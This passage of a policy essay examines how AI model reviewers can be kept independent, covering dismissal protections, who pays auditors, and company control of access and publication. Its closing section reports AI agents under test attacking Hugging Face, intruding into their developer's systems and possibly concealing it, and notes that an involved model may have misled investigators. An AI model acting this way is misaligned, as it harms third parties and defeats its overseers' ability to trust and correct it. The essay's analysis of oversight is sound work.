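The council had not yet met, so nobody was punishing James for a finding about Google's AI. The petitioners objected to her views on other matters, and objecting to an appointment is a normal part of public debate. But the other members also lost their seats, and members of a future council would have reason to think that a campaign against one of them could end it. Google had also chosen every member itself and announced no procedure for objections, so it had to decide under pressure whether to keep James, drop her or end the council. A period for objections before the appointments took effect would have allowed the same dispute with less risk to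 the council.

### The US government's testing centre, 2026

Most of the moves described above happened at the US government's centre for testing AI models within eight months. The centre began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them.

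In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director. He held the post for four days. A department official quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) said the department had decided "to move in a different direction" while Burns was still being onboarded. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a different explanation from the *Washington Post*, that the White House had him removed after realising he used to work for Anthropic. At the time, the company was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

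It is reasonable to worry about a recent Anthropic employee running a centre that tests Anthropic's models. Burns could have dealt with this by recusing himself, which means withdrawing from cases in which he had an interest. But the department's official did not give this reason, and the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, although Burns had also worked for OpenAI.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, called Fall's departure a resignation in one passage and an ouster by the White House in another. The department has confirmed only the resignation. In November the centre still had no permanent director,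 and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman replied that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation and that the whole administration was working closely together. The halt was not total, since Khanna cites a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the centre and its British counterpart.

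Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre.

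The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) described an informal version of this arrangement, citing two former government officials. Critics said the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money. Both former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from retaliation, which suggests that people close to the centre take that risk seriously, whatever the administration intends.

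Cairncross lost his own job the same month. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, in the Hindustan Times, cites a person familiar with the decision as saying that the president thought he lacked the credentials. Staff who had just learned what one superior wanted would have to start again with his successor.

The pressure seems to have come mainly from rival groups within the government, so it would be too simple to call this capture by the AI industry. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had urged officials to preserve the centre's power, and the company publicly asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Members of both parties in Congress also defended the centre's published work. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in June that more of its research would strengthen American AI developers. None of the accounts shows that anyone changed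 a finding.

CAISI continued to test models while losing influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them, but its results seem to have had little effect on that decision. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on its results.

### Vaccine advisers and nuclear inspectors

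Two cases from outside AI show what happens when someone makes full use of their power over a panel's membership. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. He said the committee had a history of conflicts of interest and that public trust could be restored only by removing every member. Former members replied in the medical journal *JAMA* that the dismissals had critically weakened the vaccine programme.

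Kennedy also justified the dismissals by saying that without them, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. The members' terms ended in different years so that no administration could replace most of them at once. But the secretary could dismiss members at will, so the staggered terms did not delay him. He named eight new members two days after the dismissals.

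In the other case, an inspected party vetoed some of its inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran and called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran's foreign ministry said the decision was a response to political misuse of the agency's board by the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

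Iran had a formal right to do this. Under the agency's standard agreement, a state can object to individual inspectors, and if repeated objections hinder inspections, the agency can refer the matter to its board. The inspectors kept their jobs, but the agency lost the use of their knowledge of Iran's sites. Those still inspecting in Iran could see that a colleague's experience had not protected him and might have made him a target.

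Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty on superintelligence in November 2025. It provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because of a suspected violation, but the inspected party has to approve the inspectors. A government hiding a training run could therefore reject the specialists most likely to recognise it.

States have a serious reason to want this veto. In the 1990s American intelligence services used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government, and someone inspecting AI systems might see trade secrets as well as military ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise: a state can reject an inspector in advance, but it can't remove anyone from the team once it has received notice of an inspection. This lets a state keep out suspected spies without letting it change the team after learning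 what the inspectors are looking for. A state could still reject the best people early, so an AI treaty that copied this rule would also need to limit the number of rejections.

### Rules for terms and dismissal

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose that AI companies set up outside bodies that control their own membership. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. Both men sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which has a similar structure.

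Staggered terms give the least protection to closely divided panels, where a single seat matters most. Suppose each of the seven members serves seven years and one term ends every year. A coalition that controls all the appointments but starts with no supporters needs four years to build a majority. In the panel divided 4–3, it needs only one more seat. It gets that seat in the first year if Member 4's term ends first, and in the fourth year at the latest.

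A fixed, non-renewable term also removes the ministry's hold over Member 4. She will still need another job afterwards, so the company may have its own hold over her, as Leaver's study of utility regulators suggested. Longer terms reduce that problem by putting the next job further off. But they also mean that a reviewer appointed for her knowledge of one generation of AI models may still be serving three generations later.

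Removal for cause means that a member can be dismissed only for stated misconduct or incapacity, so how well it protects members depends on who decides whether there is cause. If the ministry decides, it can describe a missed meeting as neglect of duty. Some designs therefore require a third party to agree. For example, the European Central Bank has to ask the EU's Court of Justice to retire a member of its executive board. Board members serve a single term of eight years.

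The dissent condition gives a rough sense of how much such consent protects a member. Suppose dismissal is the only punishment Member 4 fears, with the same loss and odds as before, so that the expected punishment without a court is 2. If a court approved one in ten bad-faith dismissals, her chance of losing the seat would fall from 50% to 5% and the expected punishment to 0.2. She would then vote honestly even if she thought her vote could not change the result.

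A duty to give notice before removing a member is a weaker protection. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing an inspector general, a watchdog inside a federal agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. A federal judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could have given the notice and dismissed them a month later.

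Appointment and removal rules also matter inside companies. Caputo examined OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the dangers of new models and passed its findings upwards. In October 2024 the chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and members had no protection against removal. But the board relied on the group to learn about risks that the chief executive might prefer to play down. Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments and that members be protected from dismissal. He accepts that this would slow decisions and take resources from other work.

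Letting a panel choose its own members takes appointments away from both the company and the ministry, but a panel whose members share one school of thought will tend to elect others from that school. If a coalition has already captured the panel, self-selection also keeps that coalition in control.

Some proposals mix the two methods. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests that groups of government evaluators and outside experts respond to reports of dangerous AI behaviour, joined by technical staff from AI companies who serve in rotation under recusal rules. These employees would bring current knowledge, and recusal would keep them off their own company's cases. But a company could still recall an employee who was too hard on one of its business partners.

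### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic uses some of these rules at the top of the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic who choose part of its board of directors. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" and note that directors appointed by the Trust now hold a majority. They also criticize it because its governing agreement is not public, trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override the Trust's decisions.

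In its 2023 description of the Trust, Anthropic confirms the one-year terms and adds that the trustees elect their successors. A trustee who annoys the company's management can therefore keep her seat if her fellow trustees support her, because management has no vote. But she needs their support every year, and a longer term would let her disagree with them more freely. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, so the company shaped the group that now elects its own successors.

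The description also supports the criticism about shareholders. If a large enough supermajority agrees, shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls these provisions a failsafe and justifies them on the grounds that the Trust is experimental. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, but the description gives no percentages, so outsiders can't work out how many investors it would take to overrule the trustees, or whether a few large ones could do it together.

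The secrecy of the agreement matters most here because the failsafe's effect depends on its threshold. A high threshold would make it a reasonable protection against trustees who went badly wrong. A low one would force the trustees to consider investors' wishes in every important decision, even if investors never used their power.

### The case for being able to remove members

Rules that protect honest members from removal also protect incompetent ones. A member may stop reading the test results, or may know too little about current models to understand them. Rules that allow removal for cause can treat the first problem as neglect of duty. The second is harder to address because the member may have done nothing wrong, and a charge of incompetence is also an obvious pretext for removing a dissenter.

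Accountability is a broader reason to let governments dismiss panel members. Voters can punish a government for a public panel's mistakes only if the government has some control over the panel. If nobody can dismiss its members, a captured or merely stubborn panel can continue for years. Kennedy made this kind of argument about the vaccine committee. Even if his claims about its members are wrong, a health secretary needs some way to deal with a committee that really has been corrupted. Dismissing members one at a time, with evidence against each, would meet that need without removing members whose conduct was sound.

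Caputo gives a reason to insulate reviewers more strongly inside companies than in government. The executive branch is at least supposed to serve the public, so giving it control over an agency doesn't necessarily conflict with the agency's purpose. In an AI company, the profit motive and the public interest can conflict, and management is responsible for profits. The argument is weaker when a government has its own stake in a model, as the ministry does in the seven-member case.

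In the United States, constitutional law limits how far Congress can protect members of federal bodies from dismissal. The leading dispute, *Trump v. Slaughter*, began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935. A district judge ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the dismissal stand while it considered whether such protections are constitutional and whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

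That order alone shows that a statute may do little to help a dismissed member. Slaughter had a written guarantee, a 90-year-old precedent and a court ruling in her favour, but she was still out of office while the case continued. Under the president's argument, a clause allowing removal only for cause would be void in any federal body that exercises executive power, including a future AI regulator with power to block a release. Caputo cites the Federal Reserve's 14-year terms as an example of independence, but the Reserve is a doubtful model for such a regulator because the Court, in another dismissal case in May 2025, set it apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

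CAISSI's director has no fixed term. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Even then, a president could leave the director's post empty or appoint someone friendlier.

The president's removal power covers federal officers, so it doesn't prevent a state from protecting the members of its own AI panel, or a company from signing a trust agreement or contract allowing removal only for cause. The easier such a promise is to amend, the less it protects members, so a reviewer considering a seat would do well to ask who can change the amendment rules and by what majority.

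## Who pays the reviewers and who chooses them

Even a reviewer whom nobody can dismiss needs an income, and in AI auditing it usually comes from the company under review. If an auditor reports bad news, the company can let her contract run out and hire somebody else, without having to sue her or get her removed.

### How a contract silences without a threat

Suppose the company in the seven-member example hires a single outside auditor instead of facing a panel. She makes a profit of 1 a year from the contract and hopes to keep it for another five years. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a bad report would end it, so she expects an honest report to lose her 0.8 × 5 = 4. Like Member 4, she values an honest report at 1 and the right result at 10. If her report can stop the release, the left side of the dissent condition is 1 + 10 = 11, which is more than 4, and she reports what she found.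 If the company can take the same model to another auditor who will pass it, her report changes nothing, so the left side falls to 1 and she keeps quiet.

Because the company is free to switch auditors, it can punish the auditor, and she loses her main reason for accepting the punishment. The company never has to mention this, because she can work it out from the renewal date.

Letting developers switch auditors favours lenient ones even when every auditor is honest. Suppose eight of ten audit firms would fail a developer's model and two sincerely consider it safe. The developer tries one firm after another until one passes the model. If other developers do the same, the two lenient firms get most of the work, and the strict ones shrink or relax their standards.

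AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the leading proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Supporters of IVOs argue that competition will keep private reviewers' standards high and up to date, but competition pushes reviewers towards whatever their customers want. That favours accuracy when the customer is an investor who will lose money on a bad report, but not when it is a developer who wants a certificate in time for a launch.

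### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds and other securities by how likely they are to pay out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold securities paid for the grades. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another that would give it. Investors relied on AAA grades for securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

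The collapse alone doesn't prove that payment distorted the grades, since an agency could have misjudged the housing market honestly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that come closer to showing it. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades, so the agency already employed people who saw the risk more clearly. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that the same companies received from an agency that charged the companies it rated and from one that charged investors. The grades differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake about housing.

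In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. A bank could then no longer refuse to pay for a rating it disliked, though it could still take its next security to another agency.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in environmental auditing, again from outside AI, directly tested what happens when someone other than the audited plant chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under this system, each plant in the experiment hires and pays a private firm to do the audit. The firm's team visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports the readings to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification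 every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

These safeguards did not make the audits reliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them as a formality, but plants kept buying them because the law required it. This weakens the argument that auditors will stay honest to protect their reputation, because a legal requirement can sustain demand for reports that nobody believes.

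Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
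3. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. This let them compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The clearest results concern airborne particles from the plants' boilers:

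| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particle limit, while repeat checks found that 59% were. The auditors seem to have invented readings slightly below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut these false passes by about 80%, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows that some continued.

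Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant in the reformed system. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, with most of the drop in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings in the comparison group shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Plants had reason to take those penalties seriously, because the regulator had cut off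 the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

The researchers introduced the parts of the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped on its own. This evidence is weaker, though, because every plant in the reformed system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could secretly add to an assigned auditor's flat fee. With repeat checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor customers.

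### What carries over to AI audits

Having a third party assign auditors and fix their fees could work for AI much as it did in Gujarat, because neither step depends on what the auditor measures. It might matter even more for AI, because a firm that audits the most advanced models has only a handful of possible customers, while a Gujarat auditor who annoyed one plant had hundreds of others.

The supply of auditors is a harder problem. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, and more firms wanted the reformed work than the researchers could use. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies and the evaluators those companies already hire. If only five firms can test a model and four of them already work for its developer, a random draw will usually pick a firm that could lose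 the developer's business.

AI audits are also harder than pollution audits to check by repeating them. Two competent people who sample the same chimney within a couple of weeks should get similar numbers. Some AI tests come close to this, since a second team can put the same fixed questions to a saved copy of the same model. But the result of testing whether a model's safeguards will stop a determined attacker depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers try. If a second team breaks safeguards that the first team passed, the first team may have been lazy, compromised or unlucky.

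Accuracy pay is therefore the riskiest part to copy. In Gujarat the researchers could treat the repeat readings as the truth, but an AI auditor whose bonus depended on agreeing with a second auditor would have an incentive to guess what the second one thinks. If most evaluators belonged to one school of thought, auditors would lose pay when they reported a danger that the school overlooks. It would be safer to limit bonuses to matters of fact, such as whether the auditor ran the tests she reported.

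### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's content panel, the Oversight Board, is the nearest working model of a panel that a company funds but doesn't employ. Meta started the board's trust with $130 million, which was meant to last six years, or about $22 million a year. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't take back money it has paid in. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the trust's legal entity holds the members' contracts, and that a separate set of trustees, who serve fixed terms, must consent before anyone ends one. A Meta executive who dislikes a ruling therefore can't stop a member's pay or dismiss her.

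The Board has often ruled against Meta. It overturned the company in four of its first five decisions, in January 2021. That May it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but rejected its indefinite length and gave Meta six months to replace the penalty. In December 2022 it criticised a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them, and concluded that the programme mainly served business interests.

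These decisions suggest that Meta's money has not made the members timid, but individual rulings do the company little harm. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on particular posts but can reject its advice on wider policy. In 2023 Meta followed the Board's order to remove a video by Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, but declined its recommendation to suspend his account. The arrangement would be much harder to sustain if a panel had the power to delay a major AI model.

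The Board also depends on Meta to refill the trust. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair announced more money, which will keep the Board running through 2028, according to Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. Meta will then decide again whether to fund the Board. No member can lose her seat over one vote, but all of them know when the money runs out, and in the year before a funding decision they may press each other to avoid a quarrel that could endanger it, much as they might under a threat to dissolve the panel.

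Carozza reports that Meta also renewed its commitments to refer difficult cases, answer the Board's questions and respond to its recommendations. If Meta let these commitments lapse, the members would keep their salaries but have much less to do.

Funding the Board further in advance would weaken Meta's hold on it. If each yearly payment covered the Board's costs six years later, a refusal to pay in 2028 wouldn't affect its budget until 2034, when many of the members who had angered Meta would be gone. At the original rate of funding, Meta would have to keep about $130 million set aside.

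### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues propose replacing this reliance on goodwill with a legal duty to pay. All reviewed companies would pay fees into a pooled fund, which would pay reviewers the companies do not choose.

A law would require developers to pay fees in advance, with higher fees for more complex work. A fund administrator would collect the money. It would operate under the body that decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, but it would have its own governance, with no role for developers or IVOs. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. The main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies.

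When a system needs evaluation, qualified IVOs would bid by submitting a plan with their questions, methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow recusal rules would oversee the choice. It would first exclude bids that fall short on expertise, security or method, then compare prices. If several good bids remained, rotation or a competition would decide. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

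The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final assessment. The evaluator would have to use certified staff and follow its approved plan. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator would not need to see the findings, which would make it harder to punish the evaluator for unwelcome ones.

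Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and retesting. This money would be released in response to documented risks or problems with the evidence, and neither the paying companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve would serve the same purpose as the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the colleges there chose readings at random, so any auditor in the reformed system could expect a check. Under the reserve, a false pass that looks ordinary may never trigger a repeat test. Kalkar and colleagues want the designation body to review some finished evaluations at random, but a convincing file can hide an improperly run test. Spending part of the reserve on random repeat tests would close this gap.

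In the earlier example, the auditor feared an 80% chance of losing her contract. If the fund reduced that to 10%, her expected loss from reporting the problem would fall from 4 to 0.5. That is less than the value of 1 she places on honesty, so she would report it even if she expected the company to bypass her.

The main objection to the fund is that it moves the power to punish evaluators without abolishing it. Whoever controls the administrator also controls the evaluators' income, so a ministry that wants a model released could pressure them through the committee. Developers also keep some leverage because there are so few of them. If a developer that supplied 40% of the fees refused to pay, evaluations of every developer's models could stop. Kalkar and colleagues guard against this by requiring advance payment, sufficient reserves and legal enforcement.

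Compulsory fees can also give those who pay them a say in how reviewers work. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 1992 American law under which drug companies pay fees towards the regulator's review of their products. Every five years, the regulator and the industry negotiate the law's terms, including target times for reviews, and Congress then renews it. AI developers could use similar negotiations to shorten evaluations, even without influencing any single finding.

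Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions in the proposal do not exist yet or have no mandate to oversee IVOs. A fund could begin with little more than an administrator and a list of qualified evaluators. But a short list would leave the committee with few choices, and evaluators would soon know which rivals were likely to check their work.

### Making insurers bear the risk

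AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they assess a model. An auditor who wrongly passes a model still keeps the fee, but an insurer that wrongly judges it safe charges too little and later pays the claims. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire demanding reviewers and to refuse to cover a developer that won't answer their questions. Developers could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money by underestimating the risk.

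This works best for losses that are common enough to measure and small enough for an insurer to pay. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The public's expected loss is $500 million a year, but the insurer's is only $10 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident. With few past accidents to learn from, the insurer could also collect premiums for years before discovering that it had charged too little.

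The insurer also covers only harm for which the developer is legally liable. AI Frontiers notes that certification under Connecticut's pilot programme for IVOs would help companies in court but not shield them completely. The more a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the more an insurer will care about the certificate rather than the model's safety.

Reviewers inside an insurance company can also come under pressure, for example from a sales team that wants them to be lenient so it can keep a large client. The rating agencies had business to protect too, but an insurer itself loses money if its reviewers give in, provided the resulting harm happens soon enough and the policy covers it.

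For catastrophic risks, a pooled fund seems better because it pays for scrutiny even if no one could cover the damage. Insurance suits smaller and more frequent harms, where claims would soon expose bad judgement. A legislature could also use both. Kalkar and colleagues list insurers among the users of IVO findings, so an insurer could set its prices using a report from an evaluator chosen by the fund.

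### What the rules of 2026 require

The strictest American rule so far is in Illinois, which requires yearly audits of developers of the most advanced models if their annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going further than the California and New York laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

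But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it a year later. The ban on paying for results covers the current fee but doesn't stop the developer from basing the next contract on those results. Illinois's audit rules also set no limit on how many years a developer may keep the same firm, whereas Gujarat had such a limit even before the experiment. Such limits have long met resistance. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, without success.

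The Act doesn't define "financial interest" either. Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a contract for other services would, such as the one Member 5's firm holds. Even the word "independent" can be read in different ways. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, observe that some people would call a consultant hired by the company a third-party auditor, while others would say the audit wasn't external because the company paid for it. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. American law has similarly restricted what financial auditors can sell to their clients since 2002.

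The audit also checks only whether the developer complied with the Act's requirements, including the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. An honest auditor may therefore have to give a clean report to a developer that follows a weak framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build up expertise. Penalties reach $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That may be less than a short delay would cost a company with a product worth billions.

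CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers had described the bill as having failed. The law leaves verification optional for developers. Kalkar and colleagues explain that an organisation must show a state agency its expertise, independence and documented methods to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise the two laws, neither takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. A state agency can turn away an applicant that a developer owns, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the approved firms.

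The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less demanding. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation that risks devaluing independent verification. Because the accord is voluntary, no court could stop a company that dislikes its auditor's findings from hiring another auditor the next year.

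## Control of access and of publication

Even a reviewer with a secure seat and guaranteed pay can't judge a model that the company won't show her, or warn anyone if the company can strike out her findings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

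### One review, from invitation to published report

Suppose the panel sends Member 7, the hardest of the seven to frighten, to examine the new model at the company's offices.

If no law requires the review, the company decides when to invite the reviewer. It can wait until it has announced a launch date, when any objection will come late and be expensive to act on.

The two sides then agree on the scope. Member 7 wants to know why the model works around its operators' limits and whether it did so more often during training. The company offers the narrower question of how often the finished model does this in ordinary use. The true answer may be "rarely", but the panel would still need answers to Member 7's questions.

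Panel members can request only records that they know or guess exist, and company staff decide which files match the request. A short deadline can limit a review as much as a missing file. If a model evades its limits in one run out of 1,000 and the panel can test 100 runs a day, the panel has a 26% chance of seeing this happen in three days and a 95% chance in thirty. Engineers could tell panel members where to look, but the company chooses whom they meet, and engineers who fear for their jobs may say little.

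Before starting, a reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement covering everything he learns inside the company, so he needs its consent to publish any of it. The company may ask him to remove a finding or to change "often" to "in some cases". It may also take so long to read his draft that the model is on sale before he can publish.

A company's veto over the report lowers the left side of the dissent condition. If the company can delete a panel member's finding, reporting it changes nothing, so *d* falls to zero. Colleagues whose respect he values will never read the finding, so *e* shrinks too. He may therefore keep quiet even though nobody has threatened him.

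Finally, the company decides whether to invite the panel again. Member 7 doesn't need another invitation for himself, but the panel can't do its work without one. He may soften his report to protect the panel's access and sincerely believe this serves the public.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation.

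On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed what they did. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded related behaviour during training, which OpenAI has said began in May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

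The investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had recently proposed that such investigations should cover both. The questions outside the scope were the most relevant to whether the incident could happen again.

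The investigators' access improved as they worked. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for about two days each time, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators revised their report substantially after each visit. On the third visit, they learned that what they had thought was the name of a project phase was an agent's name. If they had published after the first visit, they would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually received.

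They also checked for missing files by picking 100 messages that agents had sent one another and looking for the transcript behind each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check requires a second set of records to compare against the first. They noticed no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they had to rely mainly on its assurance that it had not.

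The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The six-day visit was far too short for the investigators to read the transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They list this as a limitation and say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

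OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed from the start that the investigators could describe their scope and terms. It allowed them to print 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

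OpenAI published its own account the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside analysis. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that he and his METR colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and that confirming its claims was out of scope. People who read both reports could easily have assumed that the outside investigators had seen OpenAI's account and confirmed it.

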